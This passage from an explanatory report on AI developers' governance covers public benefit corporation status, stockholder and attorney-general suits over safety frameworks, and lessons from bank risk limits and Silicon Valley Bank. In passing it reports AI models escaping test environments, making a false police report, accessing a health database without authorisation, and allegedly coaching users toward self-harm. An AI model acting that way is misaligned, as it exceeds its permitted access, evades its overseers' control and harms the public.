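The best argument for PBC status is that it frees a cautious board from justifying everything by profit. In an ordinary Delaware company, directors can consider other people's interests only as a means of benefiting stockholders. A board that stopped training for six months would need to explain how this served the company's long-term value. A PBC's board could stop because it judged the danger to the public too great. After *Drakes Landing*, Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco concluded in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that informed, disinterested PBC boards should have "significant protection and flexibility". Their law firm, Wilson Sonsini, represents Anthropic in its share sale, but the ruling supports their conclusion.

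How much freedom PBC status adds depends on the decision. The business judgment rule already gives ordinary directors wide discretion, and they could easily defend safety measures on financial grounds, since an AI developer might lose money if its model attacked a hospital. PBC status would matter more if the company were for sale. An ordinary board selling control for cash generally has to take the best price it can reasonably get, while a PBC's board could accept less from a buyer who promised to keep the safety framework.

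The same freedom protects a board that puts safety last. Under Section 365, directors "shall" balance the three interests, whereas Anthropic's lawyers wrote in 2023 that the PBC form "allows" a board to pursue them together. "Allows" better describes how the law works in practice. A stockholder can object that the directors ignored the public altogether, but has little to argue if the minutes record a sensible discussion of all three interests.

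The duty may still influence directors who never expect a lawsuit. For example, the general counsel might insist that every proposal to loosen the framework include a page on who could be harmed, which the directors would then have to read. Reading it might change a few votes, though outsiders would have no good way of knowing.

### How xAI gave up the status

A company can also stop being a benefit corporation. xAI began as one in Nevada, with the stated aim of a "material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada law required it to publish a yearly report on that impact and have an outsider assess it, according to The Decoder. xAI didn't deliver these reports and later quietly dropped the status, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. About a year after that, one of Elon Musk's lawyers still described it as a public benefit corporation.

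A month after the change, xAI started using dozens of gas turbines to power its data centre in Memphis. The timing doesn't show that the old status would have prevented this, since a company that had ignored its reporting duty might well have installed the turbines anyway. The episode is better evidence that the status matters little if nobody checks whether the company is meeting its obligations.

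Delaware's PBC provisions set no special procedure for giving up PBC status, so a company can normally do it by amending its charter with board and stockholder approval. Outside investors would struggle to force this on Anthropic after its share sale, because the Trust can elect most of the directors and the founders will control a majority of the general stockholder vote. But the founders and the board could presumably agree to it, unless the charter sets a stricter rule. OpenAI's PBC would need the Foundation's written approval to change its public benefit, and California's attorney general would get at least three weeks' notice before the Foundation agreed.

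## Who can sue over a safety framework, especially at a privately held developer?

Anyone who owns one share of a Delaware AI developer can try to bring an oversight claim against its directors. But few outsiders own shares in a private developer, and those who do may be unable to get the evidence they need. Suing a public benefit corporation's directors for giving safety too little weight is even harder, because the plaintiffs must together own 2% of the company if it is private. At OpenAI, 2% is worth at least $17 billion. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so a stake worth $2 million is enough there.

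People who own no shares need either a different legal basis, such as California's law against unfair business practices, or an attorney general willing to act.

### Which developers have public stockholders

Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that its share offering had closed, a day after trading began on Nasdaq. Investors bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026). Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price.

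Class A shares carry one vote each, but their holders can never outvote the founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026), and the seven co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. If the founders can't agree, the Class F votes are cast in proportion to the votes of all other shares. The first draft of Anthropic's prospectus did not mention the Class F share, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026).

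The founders' control could last a long time. According to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, it begins to expire only when fewer than three of them have remained in the group for 90 days in a row, and a 450-day transition follows. In the newsletter thezvi's interpretation, the prospectus lets the founders overrule the Trust if Anthropic's employees vote with them.

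The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) concludes that public stockholders could do nothing if Anthropic's managers prove unequal to the job. That is about right for voting, but a derivative suit doesn't depend on votes, so it matters more at a company whose investors can't replace the board.

OpenAI is still private. Nairametrics reported that it raised $11 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation in November 2026 and has delayed its listing. Its president, Greg Brockman, thinks it could be ready in 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the company but can appoint and remove all its directors.

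SpaceX, which now owns xAI, went public in June 2026, valued at about $1.77 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It had already moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas, where stockholders can face much stricter limits on derivative suits.

| Developer | Are its shares listed? | State of incorporation | Who has voting control |
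|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, since November 2026 | Delaware | The Trust elects most directors; the co-founders control most other votes |
| OpenAI | No; a listing is possible in 2027 | Delaware | The OpenAI Foundation chooses the directors |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Yes, since June 2026 | Texas | Elon Musk |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Yes | Delaware | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold about half the votes |
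| Meta | Yes | Delaware | Mark Zuckerberg |

Microsoft and Amazon are also listed, and neither has a controlling stockholder. Amazon is a Delaware corporation, while Microsoft is incorporated in Washington state.

### Owning the right shares at the right time

Suppose the invented developer is private, and its board has just approved the ninety-day amendment to its rule on stopping training. A former engineer wants to sue because she thinks the directors knew the company was already breaking its framework.

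She needs to own stock to bring a derivative suit. Options don't count because they only give her a right to buy shares, and restricted stock units, which are promises of future shares, don't count until the company delivers the shares. Her friend invested through a venture fund, so the fund owns the stock and its managers decide whether to sue. They may be reluctant if they want to invest in the developer's next funding round.

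She must also have owned stock when the directors did what she is suing over. Section 327 of Delaware's corporation statute imposes this rule to stop people from buying shares to sue over old mistakes. If the engineer exercised her options a week after the vote, she cannot challenge the vote, though she could challenge a later failure to monitor the extra training. She also has to keep some shares until the case ends. If another company buys the developer and cashes out its stockholders, she will normally lose her right to continue the suit.

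Under the timing rule, someone who first bought Anthropic shares on Nasdaq in November this year can't bring a derivative claim over any of the board's votes on the Responsible Scaling Policy between February and July. Only people who already held stock can, mostly founders, employees and early investors.

Many of those earlier holders will remain stockholders for a while, and the restrictions on selling their shares do not prevent them from suing. According to The Tech Portal, most agreed not to sell for up to 180 days after the listing, and the co-founders and the largest holders for up to a year, although they can sell about 3.6 billion shares sooner.

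### Getting the minutes

The engineer now has to find out what the directors knew. She can ask to inspect the company's records under section 220, because investigating possible wrongdoing counts as a proper purpose. She needs some evidence that suggests wrongdoing, but she doesn't have to prove it first. A news report that the model had escaped during the ninety days would help, and so would a former colleague's account of training that continued without the testers' approval.

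A stockholder can make this request with any number of shares. But Delaware narrowed what stockholders can get when it passed Senate Bill 21 on 25 March 2025. Potter Anderson's *2025 Year in Review* calls the bill the year's most consequential event for Delaware corporate law. Stockholders must now describe their purpose and the records they want "with reasonable particularity", and the records must relate specifically to that purpose.

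The amended section also lists the records that count, including the minutes of board and committee meetings, records of actions by the board or a committee, directors' independence questionnaires, and the papers that directors received "in connection with actions taken". The list leaves out e-mails between executives, chat messages and drafts that never reached the board. Before 2025, courts sometimes ordered companies to hand over e-mails if the formal records were thin.

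The phrase "in connection with actions taken" could make a board vote unusually useful to a stockholder. When directors vote on the ninety-day amendment, they take an action, and the engineer can ask for the slides and memos behind it. If executives make the change themselves and only brief the directors, the company can argue that the board took no action, so the briefing papers fall outside the list. A judge might read "actions" more broadly, and the engineer could still get the minutes of the briefing, though minutes can be very short.

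The statute has two exceptions for missing or inadequate records. If a company has no minutes of its board meetings, the court can order it to produce something that serves the same function. The court can also order the company to produce other specific records, but only if the stockholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that the records are essential, which is hard to do without having seen them.

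The developer can require the engineer to keep the records confidential and insist that any complaint she files incorporate everything she received. She then can't quote one alarming slide and leave out the next one, which describes the plan to fix the problem. That seems fair, but a judge may then see the company's best evidence before the engineer has questioned any witnesses.

Stockholders challenged Senate Bill 21 as unconstitutional, and Delaware's Supreme Court upheld it in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group* in February 2026. The ruling concerned the bill's new protections for transactions that involve conflicted directors or controlling stockholders. It didn't interpret the new inspection rules, but a court now seems less likely to strike them down.

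Minutes matter more at a private developer because so little other information is available. Speaking about OpenAI, Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well a company is governed when the law requires it to disclose so little. Anthropic now has to publish regular financial reports and disclose important events to investors, so a stockholder there can learn more before asking for minutes.

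### Rights that employees sign away

The engineer may have given up her inspection right years ago, because private companies often put a waiver of section 220 in the documents that employees sign to receive shares or exercise options. One reason is to keep financial information from leaking to competitors or brokers who trade private shares, but the waiver also prevents a worried former employee from reading the minutes.

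Delaware's courts haven't fully settled whether such waivers work. A company's charter can't remove the inspection right, but a contract with an individual stockholder might. In *Kortum v. Webasto Sunroofs* (2000), the Court of Chancery held that a waiver must be clear and explicit. In *Juul Labs v. Grove* (2020), a former employee of the e-cigarette company tried to inspect its records under California law, partly because he had apparently waived his rights in his option documents. The court held that Delaware law governed his inspection rights, but did not decide whether the waiver was valid.

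A ruling on a different right favours companies. Stockholders who disagree with a merger can normally ask a court to appraise their shares, but in *Manti Holdings v. Authentix* (2021) Delaware's Supreme Court let a group of them waive this right in advance. The majority emphasised that they were sophisticated investors with lawyers and bargaining power. An engineer who clicked through an option agreement on her first day at work had none of these advantages, so a judge could distinguish her case, but she would be unwise to base a lawsuit on that possibility.

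Some agreements also contain a promise not to sue. In *New Enterprise Associates v. Rich* (2023), investors in a software company had promised not to challenge certain sales of the company, even if the directors breached their duties. The Court of Chancery would enforce a narrow, reasonable promise of this kind between sophisticated parties, but not to protect directors who had deliberately harmed the company. That limit should help the engineer, because an oversight claim already requires bad faith.

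People who buy shares on Nasdaq don't sign such agreements, so a new investor with one Anthropic share may have better access to the board's minutes than an employee who has worked there for five years.

### Getting past the board

An oversight claim belongs to the company, so a stockholder must normally ask the board to bring it. If she does ask, the court will treat her as having accepted that the directors can consider the request fairly, and the business judgment rule will usually protect their refusal. Most plaintiffs therefore don't ask, and instead try to show that asking would have been futile.

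Delaware's Supreme Court set out the current test in *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021). Facebook's board had approved a plan that would have let Mark Zuckerberg give away most of his shares while keeping control of the company. Facebook dropped the plan after stockholders sued, but the dispute had already cost it tens of millions of dollars in legal fees. Another stockholder then sued to recover the money from the directors, without first asking the board to sue.

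The court asks three questions about each director:

1. Did the director receive a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
2. Does the director face a substantial likelihood of liability?
3. Does the director lack independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability?

If the answer to any question is yes for at least half of the directors, the stockholder can sue without first asking the board to do so. The stockholder in the Facebook case lost. He mainly claimed that the directors had been careless, and Facebook's charter protected them from damages for carelessness, so they faced little risk of having to pay.

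The invented developer has nine directors, so the engineer has to disqualify five. She will probably rely on the second question, so she must allege specific facts suggesting that five directors acted in bad faith before she can take anyone's testimony.

A safety committee makes the plaintiff's task harder. If three directors saw the slide about unapproved training and the other six heard only that the committee had met, she has a case against only three. She could try to show that two more depend on those three, for instance because they work for one of them, but directors don't lose their independence just by getting along. A vote of the full board partly solves this problem, because all nine directors received the same papers.

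Anthropic has seven directors, so a stockholder would need to disqualify four. KSL reported that the board's safety and risk committee has two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Even if both had ignored a serious warning, the stockholder would still need to disqualify two more directors. The obvious candidates would be the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the president, if the stockholder could show that they knew about the warning or couldn't judge it independently. But Anthropic's policy requires the whole board to approve amendments, so a suit over an amendment would involve all seven directors from the start.

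Listing may also help Anthropic's directors. Senate Bill 21 gives a listed company's directors a strong presumption of independence in disputes about certain conflicted transactions if the board has found them independent under the stock exchange's rules. The presumption wasn't written for oversight claims, but defendants will surely cite it in them.

Getting past this test doesn't guarantee a trial. The board can appoint a committee of independent directors to investigate the claim, and the committee can ask the court to dismiss it. The company can add new directors to the board to serve on the committee.

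### The 2% rule for public benefit corporations

Section 367 of the corporation statute also limits who can sue to enforce the duty to balance profit against other interests. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. The rule applies whether they sue for themselves or on the company's behalf, and in the second case they must also meet the ordinary requirements for a derivative suit.

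| Company and valuation | 2% of the company | What plaintiffs need |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI at $852 billion (March 2026) | $17.04 billion | About $17 billion of shares |
| OpenAI at $1.25 trillion (November 2026) | $25 billion | About $25 billion of shares |
| Anthropic at $1.1 trillion, just before listing | $22 billion | About $22 billion of shares |
| Anthropic at the same price, once listed | $22 billion | $2 million, or about 24,100 shares |

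These figures are approximate, because the statute counts outstanding shares and a headline valuation may include shares the company hasn't yet issued. Even so, listing cut the minimum stake at Anthropic by a factor of about 11,000. Forty investors each holding $50,000 in stock could now meet it together. At OpenAI's March valuation, 5,000 employees would need to hold an average of $3.4 million each to meet the minimum there.

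Very few OpenAI stockholders can reach the 2% threshold alone. The Foundation can, but it already chooses the company's directors. Microsoft held about 27% after the 2025 restructuring, but it sells OpenAI computing power. The balancing duty is therefore nearly unenforceable until the company lists its shares.

**Ordinary oversight claims are probably exempt from this rule.** Section 367 covers only suits to enforce the balancing requirement, and the duty of oversight comes from the duty of loyalty that directors of every Delaware corporation owe. The engineer could sue with one share if she alleged that the directors knew the company was breaking California's SB 53 and did nothing. She would need the 2% if she alleged instead that they gave too much weight to revenue when they approved the ninety days. Defendants may argue that an oversight complaint is really a balancing complaint, so her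 lawyers should avoid using the word "balance" in it.

A stockholder might also avoid the threshold by suing to enforce the mission-only clause in OpenAI's charter. She could argue that she was enforcing the charter, not the statutory balance. OpenAI would probably reply that the clause is just its version of that balance. No court appears to have decided the question.

### Where a stockholder can sue

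A Delaware company's charter or bylaws can require stockholders to bring internal disputes, including oversight claims, in Delaware's courts. They can't bar such claims from those courts, so they can't force them into private arbitration. They also can't make a losing stockholder pay the company's legal fees. An agreement the stockholder has personally signed can be stricter, which puts employees of private companies in a weaker position than people who buy listed shares.

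Claims under federal securities law are more contested. A 2025 amendment, section 115(c), deals with forum clauses for some claims outside a company's internal affairs. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses* (2026) argues that the section covers only claims people bring as stockholders. On that reading, a company could send an investor's claim about a misleading prospectus to arbitration, but not a derivative suit that makes a federal claim in the company's name. The argument is clever, but a judge might think the legislature meant to protect both kinds of claim.

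Texas lets companies restrict these suits much more than Delaware does. A listed Texas company can require stockholders to own up to 3% of its shares before they bring any derivative suit. This includes oversight claims, which section 367 of Delaware's law does not cover. If SpaceX set the 3% maximum, a stockholder would need shares worth about $53 billion at the June offering price. Stockholders could combine their holdings, but it is hard to imagine who would join such a group apart from Musk and a few very large funds.

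SpaceX's use of Texas law has made some investors worry about the next listings. The head of stewardship at New York's state pension fund said avoiding Texas would resolve many of their concerns about OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Pushed to Stay in Delaware* (2026). Anthropic listed as a Delaware company. Moving to another state later would normally require votes by both the board and the stockholders, so the directors whom the Trust elects could refuse.

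### Who would want to sue, and what they could win

Even if the engineer won, the money would go to the company, and she might gain only a few cents through the value of her shares. Her lawyers could earn a large fee, but only if they win or settle, so they will look for a case with clear documents and a large loss. A case about a framework that the board loosened would have neither if no accident had happened.

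The biggest investors have reasons not to sue. Amazon and Google each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, so either could have met even the 2% threshold. But Anthropic has also committed to pay Amazon $110 billion and Google $114.5 billion, mostly for computing, according to the Los Angeles Times. A rule that slows training could cost them money as suppliers as well as investors. Google also competes with Anthropic, and may not want a court to explain in detail what directors must do about dangerous models.

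Employees know the most of any potential plaintiffs, but their jobs and much of their wealth depend on the company. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of vested equity if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the threat after it became public. Even without such a threat, an employee who sues risks reducing the value of her own equity.

That leaves pension funds, which bring many of the most important derivative suits. They hold shares for decades, employ people to monitor governance and don't depend on the company for work. They can now buy Anthropic's shares easily, but OpenAI's are mostly out of reach except through private funds.

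Alphabet's 2025 settlement shows what such suits can achieve. Stockholders sued its directors in 2021 over years of alleged antitrust violations. Alphabet denied wrongdoing but agreed to spend $500 million over ten years on compliance. It also agreed to create a board committee for risk and compliance, which the audit committee had previously handled, and a group of senior executives who would report to the chief executive on these matters. It must keep the main changes for at least four years.

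An AI developer could settle on similar terms. It might promise that for four years no change to its safety framework would take effect without a vote of the full board. Neither executives nor directors could drop that promise, because a court would have approved it. This would be stronger than Anthropic's current clause, which the board can amend.

But Alphabet's stockholders had help that a plaintiff suing over an AI safety framework would lack. Governments on two continents had already brought antitrust cases against Google, and an American judge had ruled in 2024 that it illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The suit still took about four years, long enough for a developer to rewrite its framework many times.

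### Attorneys general

State attorneys general don't need shares or the board's permission to sue, and they can demand documents that stockholders can no longer get under section 220. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can also enforce the commitments OpenAI made during its restructuring. They have no such agreement with Anthropic, so any case against it would have to rely on generally applicable laws.

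Some states are asking courts to restrict how OpenAI develops models. Florida sued the company in June 2026 over harm to children and other ChatGPT users. In September, the state asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that request is still pending, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

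These requests go far beyond enforcing a safety framework. A judge may be reluctant to decide whether a model has the right values, but could fairly easily decide whether a company ran a test it had promised to run. An attorney general who wanted to win quickly would do better to start with a claim that the company skipped a promised test.

Attorneys general are also politicians with limited staff. They will probably choose cases with visible victims, and a missing board vote has none.

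### Founders and donors

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million when it was a nonprofit. He sued in 2024, claiming that its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose by turning it into a business. In May 2026, a jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding.

The court didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises to donors, so the main question remains open. The case does show that deadlines for suing fit poorly with a company that changes in stages, because a donor may have little proof at the first sign of trouble and may miss the deadline while waiting for more.

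Most donors would have trouble starting such a case. A donor to a charity usually can't sue over how it uses the money unless the gift came with specific conditions that the donor can enforce. Enforcement otherwise falls mainly to the attorney general. Musk also had an unusual motive, since he owned a competitor, and few donors could pay for two years of litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft.

### The nonprofits' suit

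On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a court order to stop the companies developing their most advanced models further. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It also lists recent incidents, such as a model making a false report to the Philadelphia police and another accessing an Australian government health database without authorisation.

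The nonprofit plaintiffs argue that the companies' business practices create a public nuisance. According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, the complaint alleges that the companies know of "no reliable method to control their AI systems". On this theory, a board that followed its framework perfectly could still lose, because the plaintiffs object to AI development itself.

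California's Unfair Competition Law lets private plaintiffs seek court orders and the return of money, but not damages. They must have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. Groups whose own systems nobody attacked could have trouble meeting that requirement. But in 2023, California's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association had diverted staff time to respond to Aetna's policy. The nonprofits could make a similar argument if they had to set aside other work to deal with the companies' conduct, though money spent on the lawsuit wouldn't count.

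The plaintiffs may have more trouble getting the order they want than establishing their right to seek it. A state judge would have to use a broad statute to halt the main work of five of the world's most valuable companies. California's legislature has chosen to regulate that work instead of banning it, and the companies can argue that SB 53 reflects a considered decision to let them continue under published safety frameworks.

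A narrower suit, seeking an order that a developer follow its SB 53 framework, might have a better chance. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties, but the Unfair Competition Law allows claims based on violations of other statutes, so a private group might be able to ask for such an order. The developer would reply that the legislature meant to leave all enforcement to the state. If a court sided with the group, and the framework required board approval for amendments, a nonprofit with no shares in the developer could ask the court to suspend an amendment that the directors never voted on.

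## What can AI developers learn from the risk limits that bank boards approve?

AI developers could copy much of how large banks divide responsibility for risk. Bank directors approve written limits every year, risk staff who don't answer to the business lines monitor them, and serious breaches go to the board. Developers don't yet have agreed measures of risk, long records of past losses, or government examiners with access to the company. Silicon Valley Bank failed despite having limits and examiners. When it breached one of its limits, it changed how it measured the risk.

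### How a risk appetite statement works

A risk appetite statement sets out the kinds and amounts of risk that a bank will accept. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, made these statements part of its Heightened Standards in 2014, in response to the 2008 financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, had published similar principles a year earlier.

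In the Heightened Standards, the OCC (2023) expects a bank with at least $50 billion in assets to write a two-part statement on risk. The qualitative part describes how the bank assesses and accepts risks, including those that are hard to quantify. The quantitative part sets limits that protect the bank's earnings, its capital (the cushion that absorbs losses) and its liquidity (its ability to pay customers cash on demand). The limits should be tight enough to make managers and directors cut risk before the bank is in danger.

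The Financial Stability Board's *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) defines the terms more precisely. Risk capacity is the most risk a bank can take before breaching its regulatory requirements or its obligations to customers and investors. Risk appetite is the amount it is willing to take within that capacity. Risk limits divide the appetite among business lines and types of risk, and the risk profile is how much risk the bank is taking at a given time.

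The board or its risk committee must approve the statement at least once a year, even if nobody wants to change it. An AI framework that requires approval only for amendments can go years without a vote. But the OCC is less strict than Anthropic's policy about changes to the wider risk framework, because bank directors need to approve only "significant" ones.

At some banks, executives approve the statement and the board only "notes" it. The Financial Stability Board observed that directors who approve the statement tend to understand it better. It gave no data for this, and directors who already understand the statement may be more likely to insist on approving it. It also advised supervisors to read board minutes and talk to directors, to check that the board hadn't rubber-stamped the executives' proposal.

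Three groups within the bank share the work, an arrangement known as the three lines of defence. Front-line units, such as lending and trading desks, take risks and must keep them within their limits. Independent risk managers design the framework, monitor the limits and report to the board at least quarterly. Internal auditors check the work of both groups and report to the board's audit committee.

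The OCC's standards protect the risk managers from the people they monitor. The board or its risk committee approves the hiring, firing and pay of the bank's chief risk executive, and no front-line executive may oversee the risk managers. The risk managers must also tell the directors about significant cases in which the chief executive ignores the framework or disagrees with the managers' assessment of a risk.

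### A breach, from the desk to the board

Suppose a bank has assets worth $60 billion and owes $54 billion, mostly to depositors. The difference of $6 billion is its economic value of equity. The bank owns fixed-rate bonds, which lose value when market interest rates rise. The board therefore sets a limit of 15%, or $900 million, on how much of the $6 billion the bank could lose if rates suddenly rose by two percentage points.

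In March, the bank's model puts the loss from such a rise at $780 million, or 13%. The treasury desk then moves $2 billion from short-term bills into ten-year bonds, which lose roughly 8% of their value for each one-point rise in rates. This raises the possible loss by about $320 million, to $1.1 billion, or 18%. The bank has now breached the limit, even though it hasn't lost any money yet.

A desk that breaches a limit should be the first to notice, because it monitors its own limits. If it misses the breach or hides it, the risk managers should find it in their own checks. They assess how serious it is and follow a protocol for when to tell the directors, the internal auditors and the OCC. Someone has to explain in writing how the bank will fix the problem, and the people responsible should face consequences that depend on the size of the breach and whether it has happened before.

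Under the Financial Stability Board's principles, the chief risk officer must promptly tell the chief executive and the board about a material breach of a risk limit that could push the bank beyond its overall risk appetite. The directors must then make sure that someone acts on the breach. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency can take enforcement action against a bank that doesn't follow its Heightened Standards.

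The desk could sell the new bonds, or buy a hedge that pays out if rates rise. The executives could ask the board for a higher limit. They could also change the model. If analysts assume that depositors will leave their money in low-interest accounts for longer, a rise in rates looks less harmful, because the bank keeps its cheap funding. If this assumption reduces the estimated loss by $250 million, the total falls to $850 million, or 14%, and the bank is back within its limit, although it still owns the same bonds.

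### The same parts in an AI safety framework

| Element | At a large bank | At an AI developer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | A qualitative statement and numerical limits | Capability thresholds and required safeguards | An agreed unit of risk |
| Board approval | At least once a year | At Anthropic, for every change; OpenAI's frameworks don't require a vote | A regular vote when the text stays the same |
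| Independent risk staff | The board approves the hiring, firing and pay of their head | OpenAI's leadership appoints its Safety Advisory Group | Protection from the executives |
| Audit | Internal auditors report to a board committee | Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year | A permanent team that reports to directors |
| Breaches | The bank grades them and tells the board and the OCC | Anthropic gives its board quarterly updates, and prompt notice of serious breaches | A regulator who hears about every serious breach |
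| Outside supervision | Examiners can inspect the bank and order changes | State officials receive summaries and incident reports | Routine access, and power to order less risk |

Numerical limits are the hardest part for AI developers to copy. A bank can express very different risks in dollars, but a developer has no common unit for measuring a model's ability to hack a power station and its ability to help make a virus. The Financial Stability Board says limits shouldn't be ambiguous or subjective, and a threshold such as whether a model could "significantly help" someone build a biological weapon is arguably both.

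The principles also say that a bank shouldn't base its limits strictly on what its peers do. The clauses that let OpenAI and Anthropic take other developers' risks into account give competitors more influence than a bank supervisor would probably like.

Banks also have decades of records on interest rates, unpaid loans and withdrawals, so they can test whether a limit would have protected them in earlier crises. AI developers have no record of catastrophes to test their limits against. The security incidents of 2026 provide some evidence of how often models escape a test environment, but very little evidence of how often an escape would kill people.

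A bank's limits also depend on how much it can afford to lose. That makes some sense for a bank, because its owners lose their money first, though depositors and taxpayers can suffer too. If an AI developer set its limits the same way, it could accept almost any risk to the public that it didn't expect to pay for. Its board would need to decide how much risk to impose on other people, which it can't work out from a balance sheet.

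The other large gap is the lack of examiners for AI developers. The OCC can check whether a bank's directors really discussed a limit. Neither California's enforcement powers nor Illinois's future audits give an official both routine access to an AI developer's board papers and the power to make the company reduce a risk. The regular meetings that OpenAI agreed to hold with California's attorney general are perhaps the closest equivalent to bank examinations.

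### Proposals to adapt the bank model

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a way to deal with the lack of good numbers. Unlike a capability threshold, a risk threshold limits how likely a given amount of harm can be. For example, a company might set a maximum number of percentage points by which its model may raise the chance of a cyberattack that causes a certain amount of damage.

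Risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they directly specify what the company wants to avoid, but nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities they depend on. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They also think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable.

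A bank turns its overall risk appetite into limits for each desk, and an AI developer could do something similar. Its directors could set a limit of a one-in-10,000 chance per year that its models cause $1 billion of damage. Technical staff would then work out which capabilities and safeguards are consistent with that limit. The directors could choose the limit without expertise in virology, but they would have to remember that the staff's risk estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

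Campos, Papadatos and colleagues at SaferAI developed the idea further in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). They want companies to set a risk tolerance and translate it into pairs of measurable indicators. For instance, if a model scores above a certain level on a hacking test, its safeguards must pass a matching test. A director could check a pair of results against this rule much more easily than judge whether safeguards are "adequate".

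Schuett has also applied the three lines of defence to AI companies. Research and product teams would be the first line, risk and compliance staff the second, and internal auditors the third. In *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023), he argues that auditors independent of senior management would give directors a more accurate picture of the company's risks and could receive complaints from whistleblowers. He accepts that these benefits have little empirical support and that an audit team costs money and slows people down.

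Internal audit looks like one of the easier bank practices for AI developers to copy. Auditors can check whether staff ran a required test, or left a bad result out of a slide for the board, without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. They would be less useful for judging whether the test was any good, unless some of them could have designed it themselves.

### Silicon Valley Bank's breached limits

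Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) collapsed in March 2023 after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The OCC's standards didn't apply to SVB because it was supervised by the Federal Reserve, which has similar rules for large banks. SVB had risk limits, a board that set its risk appetite measures, and an internal audit department. In its review of the failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's executives, its directors and its own supervisors.

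SVB took large deposits, mostly from start-ups and their investors, and put much of the money into long-term securities. Customers could withdraw their deposits at any time, but the securities would lose value if interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve found that, because of this mismatch, the bank had breached its limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017.

In April 2022, as interest rates rose, SVB changed its model's assumptions about how long deposits would stay at the bank. The change resolved the breach on paper but did not reduce the risk. The Federal Reserve called the new assumptions "counterintuitive", since higher rates give customers a reason to move their money elsewhere. Over the same period, the bank removed hedges that would have protected it from rising rates.

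SVB treated the risk of running out of cash in much the same way. It failed its own liquidity stress tests, then changed its assumptions so that the risk looked smaller, according to the Federal Reserve.

The directors had set measures that gave them only a limited view of these dangers. The review found that managers didn't give the full board adequate information and that the board didn't hold them accountable for managing the risks. A rule requiring directors to approve every new limit wouldn't have stopped the change of April 2022, because the bank changed the model and so didn't need to change the limit.

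The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the review, shows how weak the other lines of defence were. In May 2022, supervisors told the bank that its board's oversight of risk management was inadequate, its risk programme was ineffective and its internal auditors didn't challenge managers enough. The chief risk officer had left in April, and the bank didn't fill the post until December. In the meantime, a committee of senior risk officers, many of them new, ran the risk department.

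The bank responded to criticism by hiring risk officers with experience of large banks, and in August 2022 the directors received a summary of the gaps in its risk management. But the reviewers thought SVB was concentrating on satisfying its supervisors instead of managing its actual risks. SVB could make progress on those gaps without selling the bonds that later caused it to fail.

The supervisors had much of the information they needed. According to the Federal Reserve, one of its reports on the last quarter of 2021 noted that SVB was in breach of its limits on economic value of equity, the measure in the example above. In June 2022, another report listed SVB among the banks with the largest unrealised losses relative to their capital.

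But supervisors had rated SVB's management satisfactory as recently as May 2021, and a new team was reluctant to reverse that rating within months. The bank's good financial results also reassured them. They downgraded its governance in August 2022, seven months before it failed, but didn't take formal enforcement action over the problems they had found in May 2022. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended guidance that would make supervisors assess future risks as well as current financial indicators.

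SVB's failure shows that an accurate warning can reach several groups of people, including examiners with legal powers, without anyone making the bank reduce the risk. A single failure doesn't mean that risk limits are useless, especially since banks that respond properly to a breach rarely make the news.

### Changing the test at an AI developer

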